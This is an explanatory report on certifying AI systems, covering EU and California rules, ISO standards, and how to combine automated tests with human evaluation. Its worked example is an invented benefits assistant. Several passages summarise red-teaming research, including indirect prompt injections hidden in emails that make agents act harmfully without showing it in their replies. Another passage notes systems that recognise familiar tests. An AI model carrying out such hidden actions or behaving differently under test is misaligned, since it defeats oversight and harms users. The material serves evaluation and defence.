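# Certifying AI systems with automated tests and human evaluation, and recertifying them when they change

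## What an AI certificate says and who issues it

An AI certificate is a formal statement by an independent body that a named AI system, or an organisation's way of managing its AI, meets stated requirements. Certification is routine in older industries. Engineers certify lifts, for example, for passengers who could not inspect the machinery themselves. AI systems are harder to certify because they can answer the same question differently on different days, and a supplier can replace part of a system overnight without any visible sign. Assessors use automated tests, which software runs and scores without a person reading each result, and human evaluation, which covers anything that relies on people's judgement, from experts grading answers to interviews with staff.

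The EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires an outside assessor's certificate to give the provider's name and address, the conclusions of the examination, any conditions on the certificate's validity, and the data needed to identify the system. The provider is whoever develops or commissions the system and offers it under their own name. The certificate covers only the system that the assessor examined, used for its intended purpose (the use for which the provider offers it), so it is poor evidence about later versions and no evidence about uses that nobody assessed.

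### An example: the benefits assistant

In this invented example, a public agency that pays housing, disability and unemployment benefits wants an AI assistant to answer claimants' written questions. Its engineers build the assistant on a general-purpose model (an AI model usable for many tasks) rented from another company. They add instructions, a searchable copy of the benefit rules, access to the claimant's case file, and a way to hand a conversation to staff. The assistant's intended purpose is to explain the rules and the next steps, while caseworkers still decide every claim.

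The agency asks an outside assessor to certify that the assistant meets four requirements:

- Trained caseworkers find at least 88% of its answers acceptable.
- Fewer than 1 conversation in 1,000 discloses another person's data.
- Claimants with limited literacy can act on the answers.
- Difficult cases reach a member of staff.

If the assistant passed, up to 12 in every 100 of its answers could still be unacceptable. If it held 200,000 conversations a year, a disclosure rate just under the limit would mean that nearly 200 of them disclosed somebody's data. The agency, and the public it answers to, should decide whether that is tolerable before the assessment, because certification only shows whether a system meets the limits, however lax they are.

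### Model, system or organisation

The assessor could examine the model underneath the assistant, the assistant itself, or the agency that runs it. People call all three "certified", although the certificates prove quite different things.

A certificate for a model would cover the model as its developer ships it, such as how reliably it refuses to help with weapons or how accurately it answers questions about a long document. It would not cover most of what the agency needs to check. The developer has never seen the agency's instructions, rulebook or case files, and even an excellent model will give wrong answers if the rulebook is out of date. Testing the model also can't show that difficult cases reach staff, because that depends on somebody at the agency picking up the conversation.

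A certificate for a system in a given use covers the model, instructions, data and handover together. Of the three certificates, only this one could directly address the agency's four requirements. It does not cover other uses, so it would not apply if the agency used the same assistant for tax questions, or if a neighbouring agency copied the assistant and loaded different rules. It describes the system at the time of assessment, and some later changes will require a new certificate.

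Organisations can obtain certificates too. ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system: the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal checks by which an organisation governs its AI. An auditor checks whether the organisation has these arrangements and follows them. The standard sets no minimum accuracy for any product, so an agency could hold the certificate while caseworkers rejected 30% of its assistant's answers, provided it had found the problem and was dealing with it under its own procedures. A small agency with an excellent assistant but no written procedures would fail.

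This certificate is the easiest to misread, because a company can display the badge beside a product. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced in January 2025 that it had obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certification. The certification covers how Anthropic manages its AI work. It doesn't certify Claude's answers, let alone those of a benefits assistant that someone else has built on Claude.

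### Who assesses, and who checks the assessor

Conformity assessment is the procedure that shows whether requirements are met. The AI Act's definition, quoted in the European Union's *Annex VI*, does not depend on who carries it out, so a provider may sometimes do it alone, which the Act calls internal control. *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, lists the steps. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and checks that it designed and developed the system as the documentation describes. No outsider has to review anything before launch. A system assessed this way has undergone conformity assessment but strictly speaking has no certificate, because no independent body has made a statement about it.

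There is a reasonable case for letting providers assess their own systems. They know the systems best, have full access to them, and can repeat a test on the day they change something. But they also want to sell the product, which gives them a reason to be lenient. An outside assessor has less reason to be lenient, but usually has less access too, and the company being assessed normally pays the assessor.

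Assessors are themselves checked through accreditation, which is official confirmation that they are competent and independent. National accreditation bodies grant it for a particular scope. The relevant standard for certifiers of AI management systems is ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025. A firm with that accreditation has shown that it can audit an organisation's procedures, but not that it can measure how often a chatbot leaks personal data, which requires different staff and methods. A buyer should therefore ask what an assessor's accreditation covers.

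Two other things often get mistaken for certificates. One is an audit report, which sets out what an auditor examined and found. California's new law on AI auditors, AB 1405, has a good list of what belongs in one. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the report must include the scope, the results with supporting documentation, suitable remedies for each deficiency, and the audit's limitations, including anything in scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in access. An audit need not end in a pass or a fail, so a reader can learn a lot from the report and still not know whether the system passed. A certificate is issued only if the system passed, but it leaves out most of the detail, so the agency would do well to get both.

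The other is a benchmark score, which is a system's result on a fixed set of test questions. If the assistant's underlying model scored 94% on a public test of legal reasoning, that might be a fair reason to rent it. But nobody chose those questions to represent the agency's claimants, set 94% as the level the job requires, or took responsibility for a decision based on the score. An assessor may use benchmark results as evidence for a certificate, but not as a substitute for one.

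### The EU AI Act

The European Union has the most developed legal scheme. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, places its heaviest requirements on "high-risk" systems. These requirements cover risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, among other things. Some high-risk systems have uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as biometrics, hiring and credit scoring. The others are products, or safety components of products, that already need an outside assessment under EU safety law. The Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models and provides no certificate for them.

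Not every high-risk system needs assessment by a notified body, an outside assessor that a member state has designated for this work. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of most Annex III systems assess themselves, and even a biometrics provider may do so if it has applied the right standards. BriefGlance's *EU's AI Watchdog*, a news item whose headline describes the testing company DEKRA as the first to certify high-risk biometric technology, therefore overstates the requirement when it calls assessment by a notified body "non-negotiable" for permitted high-risk systems.

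| High-risk system | Who carries out the conformity assessment | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics (Annex III, point 1) | The provider or a notified body, at the provider's choice, if the provider has applied harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Other listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and benefit eligibility (Annex III, points 2 to 8) | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
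| AI in products such as toys, lifts and medical devices (Annex I, Section A) | Whoever the law on that product designates, which may be a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

Harmonised standards are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, and a provider that follows them is presumed to comply. They are running late. A biometrics provider has to go to a notified body if there are no harmonised standards and the Commission hasn't issued common specifications as a substitute, so the delay pushes more work towards outside assessors, at least for biometrics. When the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority, a public market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

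The dates in the table replace an earlier timetable, under which most high-risk duties would have applied from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them when it came into force on 27 July. The preamble to the law's official publication, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the compliance burden partly to late standards and partly to member states' delay in setting up their assessment frameworks. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Conformity assessment is therefore not yet compulsory. Although Article 43, which covers it, is in Section 5, the provider's duty to undergo it is in Section 3, as Access Now, a digital-rights organisation, points out in a consultation response.

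The Omnibus also changed the rules for products. Under the new Article 43(3), an assessment under product law must cover the provider's quality management system as well as the AI requirements. Notified bodies that already work under those product laws have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act. A manufacturer that could previously avoid outside assessment by following harmonised standards can still do so if it also follows standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. Machinery is no longer in this group and now follows its own regulation.

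Annex III (European Union, 2024) classifies as high-risk the AI systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, were meant to make classification easier. The Commission's *Essential Services* page lists systems that decide whether to grant a benefit as high-risk. The Commission's examples of systems that are not high-risk include one that matches people with suitable support services and pre-fills their applications. The benefits assistant looks closer to this second example because it explains rules and caseworkers decide, but it reads case files, whereas the Commission's matching system uses anonymised data. The agency would have a much weaker argument that the assistant is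 not high-risk if the assistant began telling claimants that they do not qualify, or if caseworkers started to rely on its assessment of a claim.

Even then, no notified body would be involved. Benefits fall under point 5 of Annex III, so the agency, as provider, would do its own assessment. It might also have plenty of time to comply. The amended Article 111 generally exempts a high-risk system already in service on 2 December 2027 until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The agency would also need a written agreement with the model's supplier about information and technical access. Any assessor of a system built on someone else's model would want to see that agreement.

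Article 43(6) lets the Commission require notified bodies to assess the uses that are now self-assessed, without a new act of parliament. It must first consider how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have the capacity to take over. Capacity may be the more important consideration for some years.

### California's two laws

On 9 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws about the people who assess AI. Neither law creates a certificate for AI systems or requires developers to obtain one.

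SB 813 creates an official status, "independent verification organization", for AI auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing an AI system's or model's risks and in choosing the metrics and methods for doing so. The text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements, the criteria for designating these organisations and the procedures for suspending them. Designated organisations must report every year on their methods, funding and governance. The law expressly does not require anyone to engage one, or to undergo an audit, as a condition of developing or deploying AI. A California State Senate press release for the bill's author, Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary.

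In an early version of the bill, private organisations would have certified models and applications, and a developer with a certificate would have had a defence against claims for injury or property damage. A later version weakened the defence to a presumption of reasonable care, which a claimant could rebut. Legislators eventually removed both the certificates and the protection. Under the remaining provision, an audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Developers therefore have less reason to pay for an assessment, but they also can't buy immunity from a lenient assessor.

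California's AB 1405 regulates the auditors. The Government Operations Agency must open a public register by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California. They must keep the evidence behind their results for at least ten years. The register must display a notice that registration is not an endorsement by the state.

Both laws define a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that state law requires for an AI system or model. Under an earlier draft of SB 813, auditors would instead have judged whether the AI itself met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. The audit defined in the final wording is closer to an ISO/IEC 42001 audit than to a product test. An assessor who checked only whether the benefits assistant's answers satisfied caseworkers might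 not be conducting a covered audit.

### The United Kingdom and private schemes

The British government has started with the people who assess AI. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* of September 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology planned a consortium to develop a code of ethics and a skills framework for them, as groundwork for certifying or registering them. The department also announced an £11 million fund for new assessment methods. It did not propose compulsory certificates for AI systems.

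Most AI certificates today are therefore voluntary and come from private firms. Commercial certifiers certify management systems under ISO/IEC 42001, and newer schemes such as AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, combine a review of an organisation's controls with tests of the product. The benefits agency would be buying from this market. None of the laws described here requires it to have an outside body certify its assistant, and no public authority has written its four requirements for it. The agency must therefore agree with the assessor on what counts as an acceptable answer or a difficult case before anyone runs a test.

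## Deciding what to test automatically and what to give to people

Those definitions have to be precise, or the assessor will measure whatever is easiest to measure. For example, the agency and the assessor must settle whether a difficult case has reached staff when the assistant forwards it or only when somebody opens it. They should choose a method only after they have settled these definitions.

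### Turning a requirement into evidence

For each requirement, the assessor works through four steps:

1. State the claim in words that two assessors would apply in the same way.
2. Describe the population of inputs, meaning the questions, users and circumstances that the claim covers.
3. Describe the harm of a wrong pass: who suffers, and how badly, if the assessor certifies a system that does not meet the requirement.
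4. Choose the method, or mix of methods, most likely to expose a false claim.

The claim for the disclosure limit is that fewer than 1 conversation in 1,000 reveals another person's data. It needs a rule for joint claims, where a couple share a file and the claimant may legitimately see some of the partner's details. The population includes both ordinary conversations and attempts to get a former partner's address. Nobody knows what share of next year's conversations will be such attempts, so the assessor needs two claims: a rate for ordinary use, and a separate statement of how the assistant held up against attackers with a given amount of time and access. This requirement justifies more spending than the others because the harm ranges from embarrassment to violence, and the agency can't take an address back once the assistant has given it out.

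The population is easy to get wrong. The agency's old correspondence is a good source of realistic questions, but it contains nothing from people who never wrote because they found it too hard, and the third requirement is about those people.

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose that a public authority set the tolerated failure rate and the range of inputs, because how much harm to accept is a value judgement. Settling everything before the tests also helps in practice, because someone who has seen the results can usually find a definition of "difficult" that lets the system pass.

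Legal requirements take more translating. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank's developers and compliance staff to turn the EU AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems (Articles 9 to 15) into questions whose answers can serve as evidence. Their example is a recruitment system built on another company's model. The company building such a system may be unable to answer some of the questions because only the model's developer has the information. The benefits agency, for instance, can't describe the data its model was trained on. Unless its agreement requires the supplier to share that information, the assessor has to rely on how the finished assistant behaves.

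### What makes a requirement suitable for software

Software can mark an answer if somebody can write down the correct one in advance. For example, a program can check whether the assistant gave the right savings limit for housing benefit. But nobody can write down every acceptable reply to a claimant whose husband has just left and who doesn't know what she is entitled to. Either a caseworker has to mark that reply, or an automated grader (a program, usually a language model, that marks outputs in place of a person) can mark it if somebody has compared the grader's marks with caseworkers' marks.

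Software is also better suited to finding rare failures. If the assistant disclosed data in 1 conversation in 1,000, a caseworker who read 200 conversations would have an 82% chance of seeing no disclosure. Software can check tens of thousands. The next section covers how many the assessor needs.

Human evaluation is needed where the harm depends on how somebody reacts, because inspecting the text can't show how people will interpret it. For example, a correct answer can still cost a claimant money if it says "you may wish to send evidence" and the claimant, who has to send it by Friday, thinks it's optional.

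People are also better able to find failures that nobody has foreseen, since an automated test can only check for something its designer thought of. Disclosures are rare, which is a reason to test for them with software, but some will happen in ways nobody expected, so people need to look for them too. Most requirements worth certifying need both automated tests and human evaluation.

### Automated methods

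A fixed question set is a list of inputs with a rule for marking each output. Assessors use it to catch factual errors, such as an out-of-date savings limit, and to check that what worked last month still works. Running it costs very little, and most of the expense is in writing the questions and updating the expected answers whenever the benefit rules change. The set can't catch an error that nobody wrote a question about, and the score depends on how the author happened to phrase each question.

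Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, measured how much phrasing affects a model's safety score. They took 160 dangerous requests from an existing safety test, generated 20 versions of each that kept the harmful content but changed the formatting and the surrounding instructions, and gave them to 11 language models. Another model judged whether each of the 35,200 responses was a proper refusal. For most of the models, the safety score varied by at least 5 percentage points between the best wording and the worst, and for Mixtral 8x7B it varied by 20.

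This result is the origin of the claim that small changes of wording flip refusals in 5 to 20% of cases. Levy and Perl cite it as the rate at which leading models switch between refusing and complying, but Stanovsky and colleagues measured the spread in each model's overall score. If ten requests went from refusal to compliance under a new wording and ten others went the opposite way, the score would stay the same although 20 answers had changed. The share of flips could therefore be larger than the spread. But some of the spread may be chance, because a model can answer the same prompt differently on different occasions. Differences were statistically significant in a median of only 11 out of 45 pairs of wordings. The models were also fairly small, at 7 to 70 billion parameters, so the figures are a poor guide to a current commercial model. An assessor should measure the spread on the system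 itself, by asking each question in several wordings and reporting the range as well as the average.

Stanovsky and colleagues go further and conclude that regulators should not rely on benchmarks at all. A car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h should withstand one at any lower speed, because engineers understand the physics. Nobody has a comparable theory of which untested prompts a language model will handle. This is a good argument against assuming a score holds beyond the inputs tested. It is weaker against a test whose questions are a random sample of the agency's real correspondence, because statistics can then partly justify generalizing to untested inputs, as physics does for cars.

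Simulated users are language models that play the part of a claimant over a whole conversation. They can expose failures that appear only after several turns, such as the assistant forgetting that a claimant has already mentioned a disability, and they cost far less than recruiting people. But they are more cooperative than real users. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks that researchers normally run with a simulated customer, and compared them with 31 simulators. The simulators gave all their information at the start and rarely expressed uncertainty. When the AI agent made a mistake, they changed their approach without complaint, whereas people objected. The agent succeeded more often with simulators than with people. On the researchers' 0-to-100 index of likeness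 to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. Using a more capable model did not reliably make the simulated customer more realistic.

The errors also vary with the difficulty of the task and the user's dialect. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran retail tasks from the same test with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated users made the agent look better than it was on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones, so an assessor can't correct the score by subtracting a fixed amount. They were the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. A benefits agency serves many people whose English is far from standard written English, and simulated claimants are likely to be least realistic for these people,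 whom the agency most needs to hear from.

Automated attacks, also called automated red teaming, use software to search for inputs that make the system break a rule. Assessors can run them overnight and repeat them after every change. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) puts the average cost of generating one successful test case against an AI agent at no more than $0.10, but that excludes building the attacking software and having somebody check that its successes are real. Automated attacks also have a reputation for being repetitive, which OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* attributed to their tendency to reuse known strategies or produce new ones that didn't work. Newer attacking software is much better, as the comparisons below show, but people still set its goals.

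Log checks examine what the system did, while the other methods mostly examine what it wrote. They matter most for systems that can open files, send messages or change records. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which people hid malicious instructions in material that an AI agent would read, such as an email or a web page. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the final reply. A grader reading only the replies would have missed this, so in 39 of the 41 scenarios the organisers used a program to check whether the agent had carried out the harmful action.

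For the benefits assistant, the assessor could fill a test copy of the case files with invented claimants, each with a unique made-up address and phone number. If one of those addresses appears in somebody else's conversation, the assistant has disclosed data, and a simple text search will find it. Logs will also show every file the assistant opened. But the search would miss a paraphrase, such as telling a man that his former wife now lives near the hospital. A log entry recording that the assistant forwarded a case also doesn't show that anyone dealt with it. Zhou and colleagues found a similar limitation in customer-service tasks, where an automatic check compares the final state of the database with the expected one. Its results had little to do with how good people thought the service was.

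### Human methods

In expert grading, people who know the job mark a sample of outputs. Caseworkers can spot advice that is technically correct but bad for the claimant, such as recommending a new claim when an appeal would pay more. At an assumed five minutes an answer, grading 500 answers takes about 42 hours, or twice that if two caseworkers mark each one. A sample of that size lets the assessor estimate how often ordinary answers are unacceptable, but it is too small to reliably measure a failure that occurs once in a thousand answers. Because the graders know the rules so well, they may also miss what a claimant would misunderstand.

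Human graders get tired and disagree with one another, problems to address when checking automated graders. They may also defer to an automated grader's marks if they can see them. Stanovsky and colleagues favour human oversight for high-risk systems but warn that it can turn into rubber-stamping. Sensible precautions are to keep sessions short, hide the automated marks, and repeat some answers to see whether the same person marks them the same way.

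Human red teamers look for failures that are not yet on anyone's list, but their results depend heavily on who takes part. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed a set of public challenges in which 41.1% of the 1,674 participants never solved a challenge, while the most active one made 37,698 of the 214,271 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues also found that a small number of skilled people disproportionately influenced the results, so an assessor who hires three red teamers is partly measuring those three people. An exercise can also end before the failures run out. In the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, the number of successful attacks kept rising in rough proportion to the number of attempts until the end.

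That competition had a prize pool of $40,000 and produced 8,648 successful attacks, or about $4.60 in prize money for each. This figure isn't directly comparable to the ten cents for *AutoRedClaw*, because the targets were different and neither includes the cost of the staff who built and ran the exercise. The agency would pay much more per finding, because its red teamers would need to learn the benefits system first.

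User studies observe people from the intended audience as they use the system. For the third requirement, the assessor would recruit claimants with limited literacy, have them ask the assistant a question, and then ask them to follow its answer. Watching whether they pick the right form is better evidence than asking whether the answer was clear, since people often say yes to be polite. Recruiting for these studies is slow, and they are too small to detect rare failures. They can also be unrealistic. The participants in the study by Zhou and colleagues were online workers playing assigned roles, and a person pretending to be behind with the rent may read more calmly than someone who really is.

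Interviews and document review cover what happens around the software. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors of leading AI developers should have evidence from staff interviews and governance records. They also argue that tests of a model or system in isolation can't settle every claim about safety, because risk also depends on how the organisation behaves. For the benefits assistant, an interview might reveal that nobody watches the handover queue on Friday afternoons, which no test of the assistant would show. But staff tend to describe the procedure as it should work, so the assessor should compare their account with the logs. This work takes skilled people days, and the findings are hard to reduce to a number. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to automate their procedures wherever feasible. That is reasonable for collecting and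 comparing records, but less so for working out why a supervisor hesitated before answering.

### Human and automated red teaming compared

Researchers have compared people with software most directly in red teaming. Mulla and colleagues studied 30 challenges on Crucible, a site where participants try to make language models break set rules, using data from February 2024 to March 2025. Participants who used any automation on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand. Purely automated efforts succeeded 76.9% of the time, and those that mixed automated and manual work succeeded 63.1% of the time. People working by hand were faster, when they succeeded, on some challenges that called for creative reasoning.

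However, the participants chose their own methods, and those who can write attack software are probably better at attacks anyway. The researchers also had to infer who was using automation. One of their rules classed any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated, so the automated group contains the most persistent people almost by definition. The figures are good evidence that skilled people with software do well, but weaker evidence that software would have improved everyone else's results.

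OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports a larger gap in a better-matched test. GPT‑Red is a language model that OpenAI trained to attack other models. On a replica of the scenarios from the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, it found a successful attack against OpenAI's GPT‑5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red teamers. The accompanying paper (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *GPT-Red*, 2026) helps explain the difference. GPT-5.5, an ordinary model, did about as well as people when it had to write its attack without trying it on the target, and considerably better when it could experiment first. Part of the advantage therefore comes from repeated trial and error, which is a good reason to use software for this kind of testing.

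Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two attack success rates are comparable only if they stand for the same underlying quantity and both measure it accurately. Even within one exercise, two rates can differ widely. In the Crucible data, 1.97% of individual attempts succeeded, but participants eventually solved 48.8% of the challenges they took on. An assessor's report should therefore give the number of attempts, the attackers' access, and the definition of success beside every rate. An attack success rate also doesn't measure how often ordinary claimants will run into the same failure.

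Even allowing for these problems, software now seems clearly better than people at searching for a specified kind of failure in a specified setting, but that doesn't make people dispensable. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, points out that every such comparison relies on a list of harms that somebody drew up beforehand, and that searching the list harder won't reveal what is missing from it. He cites bank security as a precedent. Academic cryptographers had spent years testing the mathematics of their systems when a 1993 survey of cash-machine fraud found that nearly all of it came from faulty implementation, deployment mistakes and exploited staff procedures.

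He also ran a small experiment, putting 75 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model, in English and in machine translation into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The model gave no unsafe answers in English and 35 out of 375 in the other languages. Software did both the translating and the marking, and no Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba answers, so the exact rate deserves little weight. The experiment still fairly illustrates how people and software can divide the work. A person thought of adding the languages, and software then did the rest in two hours on a laptop.

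Automated attackers can invent new attacks, but that is different from noticing a harm that nobody had listed. An early version of GPT‑Red found a class of attack that was new to its developers, but it was a way to reach a goal they had already set. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT‑Red missed, and OpenAI continues to use human red teamers.

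People also shape automated red teaming through the instructions they write for it. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 human and automated exercises and found wide variation in how the instructions named the target, defined harm and gave examples. They then ran 22,500 automated attacks with the same attacking software, changing only the instructions. Very broad and very specific descriptions of the risk both produced more successful attacks than descriptions in between. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples and less often when they explicitly defined harm. An assessor who defines "personal data" for the attacking software might therefore find fewer disclosures than one who gives it examples. Feffer and colleagues recommend publishing the instructions along with the results, and an assessor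 comparing two versions of a system should use the same instructions for both.

OpenAI keeps GPT‑Red for internal use, so the agency's outside assessor would have to use a weaker attacker. OpenAI also trained its later model GPT‑5.6 on GPT‑Red's attacks, which partly explains GPT‑Red's low success rate against that model. An assessor should prefer an attacker that the developer did not train the model against.

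### From one discovery to a permanent test

People and software are most useful in a loop, in which a person finds a new kind of failure and software then looks for more of it. Suppose a red teamer discovers that the assistant, when asked about an old joint claim, reads out the former partner's current address from the shared file. The assessor would go on as follows:

1. Describe the failure in general terms: the assistant reveals details that one party to a joint claim added after the couple separated.
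2. Have software write variants. Five family situations, three benefits, four languages and ten wordings would give 600.
3. Have a person read a sample of the variants, to remove any in which the disclosure would be legitimate.
4. Run the rest, and give the agency the results so that it can fix the cause and not just the one conversation.
5. Add the variants to the permanent test set and run them again after every change.

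The discovery can also come from a complaint, a caseworker or a journalist, but it generally has to come from somebody who knows the field. A practitioner interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) said that human experts must supply the first cases when automated tools have no data or templates to start from. Software can occasionally make the discovery too, particularly when harm builds up over more conversations than anyone has time to read. In *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026), an automated test identified a chatbot that had high scores from patients but also many adverse outcomes. The clinicians who reviewed the results said that such slow-building risks were hard to catch by any other method. Clinicians still had to recognise the pattern, which one of them remembered from the start of their career.

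In the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The organisers kept up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, and made these 2,679 attacks into a standing test. They withheld most of them from the public, and plan to hold new rounds because fixed sets of attacks go out of date quickly.

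They were right to expect that. When Wallace and colleagues replayed the competition's human attacks against GPT-5.6, the model resisted all of them, although one was wrongly marked as successful. New attacks by GPT‑Red in the same scenarios still succeeded in a little under 4% of attempts. A perfect score on the permanent set is therefore evidence that old failures have stayed fixed, but not that an attacker would fail today, so the assessor needs some new attacks for every certificate. The problem is worse with systems that recognise familiar tests, as a later section explains.

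### An emotion-recognition system with no demographic data

Mapping requirements to evidence can expose a gap before anyone runs a test. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, worked through the process with software that reads emotions from faces, a use the AI Act lists as high-risk. The software came from an art installation in which a film changes with the viewer's expression. They rebuilt the software and assessed it against a catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The catalogue is a long questionnaire on six aspects of trustworthiness, and they examined two of them, reliability and fairness. This was a self-assessment, so it produced no certificate.

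The researchers could not answer the fairness questions. To show that the software works equally well for different groups, an assessor needs to know which group each face in the test data belongs to. The data had no such labels, so the records could not show whether the original system was fair. The researchers used another program to estimate the race, sex and age of the people in the pictures, and found that the images were mostly of white and middle-aged people. They then assembled a broader, labelled set of images and trained a new model. Any mistakes the labelling program made also affect the new model's fairness figures.

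Testing also revealed a reliability problem that a review of documents alone would have missed. The old model's documentation gave its accuracy in choosing among four emotions, which was about 54% in the rebuilt version. But the model's average confidence in its answers was only about 27%, compared with 25% if it had rated all four emotions equally likely. Autischer and colleagues conclude that the model was undependable. Low confidence doesn't make the answers less accurate, but it does mean that nobody could have used the confidence score to tell good readings from bad ones.

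| Measure | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 53.88% | 68.19% |
| Average confidence | about 27% | 78.7% |
| Accuracy for women / men | not measurable | 69.78% / 66.22% |
| Accuracy for people aged 70 and over | not measurable | 45.61% |

The researchers judged that the new model met the catalogue's criteria for both aspects. However, it would have failed their 60% minimum for overall accuracy if they had applied that minimum to people over 70. They did not fix this because they couldn't find more pictures of older people, who were not the installation's main audience. They say that other uses would require a solution before certification. Their reasoning may be good enough for an art installation, but an agency that pays disability benefits could hardly say that older people are not its main audience.

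### Methods for the benefits assistant

The agency's files record claimants' ages but not how well they read, so analyzing past conversations can't show whether the assistant works for people with limited literacy. The assessor has to recruit such people to test it. Software can do more of the testing for the other requirements.

| Requirement | Automated tests | Human evaluation | Why this division |
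|---|---|---|---|
| Trained caseworkers find at least 88% of answers acceptable | Questions with known answers, each in several wordings; an automated grader for extra volume, once checked against caseworkers | Caseworkers grade a random sample of answers to real questions | The requirement is about caseworkers' judgement, and nobody can write down every acceptable answer |
| Fewer than 1 conversation in 1,000 discloses another person's data | Large numbers of simulated conversations using invented case files; searches for planted details; log checks of files opened; automated attacks | Red teamers look for new routes to disclosure; a person reviews every suspected case | The failure is too rare for people to count, but some of its causes are unforeseen |
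| Claimants with limited literacy can act on the answers | Checks of sentence length, dates and links, to remove obvious problems beforehand | A user study in which such claimants try to carry out the advice | The harm depends on what the reader does next |
| Difficult cases reach a member of staff | Scripted difficult cases; logs that follow each one until somebody opens it | Caseworkers define "difficult"; the assessor interviews staff and reviews rotas | Software can trace a case to an unread queue, but staff have to explain why nobody read it |

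## How many automated tests a pass requires

For the disclosure requirement, the assessor has to decide how many simulated conversations the software should run. Even 500 conversations without a disclosure would prove little, because an assistant that disclosed data in an average of 1 in 1,000 conversations would have about a 61% chance of disclosing nothing in 500.

Before testing, the assessor needs a tolerated failure rate, the highest rate at which the system may fail and still pass. It can't be zero, because no finite number of tests can show that a system never fails. The assessor also needs a confidence level. At 95%, a system whose failure rate is exactly at the limit would pass by luck no more than 1 time in 20. This doesn't mean that a certified system has a 95% chance of being within the limit, because that chance also depends on how good the system was likely to be before testing.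 Finally, the assessor needs to define the population of inputs the rate refers to, because a rate such as 1 in 1,000 is meaningless without one.

Tests can measure how often the assistant discloses data, but people have to decide how often is too often. At 200,000 conversations a year, a limit of 1 in 100 would allow up to 2,000 disclosures and a limit of 1 in 10,000 up to 20. The stricter limit costs more to test and may delay a service that many claimants need, which has to be weighed against the harm to people whose data is disclosed. Levy and Perl compare the choice to setting a speed limit, where society accepts some accidents in exchange for mobility, usually without saying so.

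### The zero-failure rule

Suppose the assistant discloses data in a share p of conversations, and each test is an independent random draw from the population. One test comes out clean with probability 1 − p, so n tests all come out clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this must be no more than 0.05 when p is at the limit:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives:

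n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a limit of 1 in 100, the right-hand side is 298.1, so the assessor needs 299 clean tests. For 1 in 1,000, it is 2,994.2, so 2,995 are needed. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend a shortcut to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*: after n cases without a complication, the risk could still be as high as 3/n. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations can therefore rule out only a risk above about 3%.

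Raising the confidence level to 99% would also increase the number of tests, from 2,995 to 4,603. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests software that controls simulated robots, requires only about 45 runs without a failure, because it accepts 90% confidence and a failure rate of 1 in 20.

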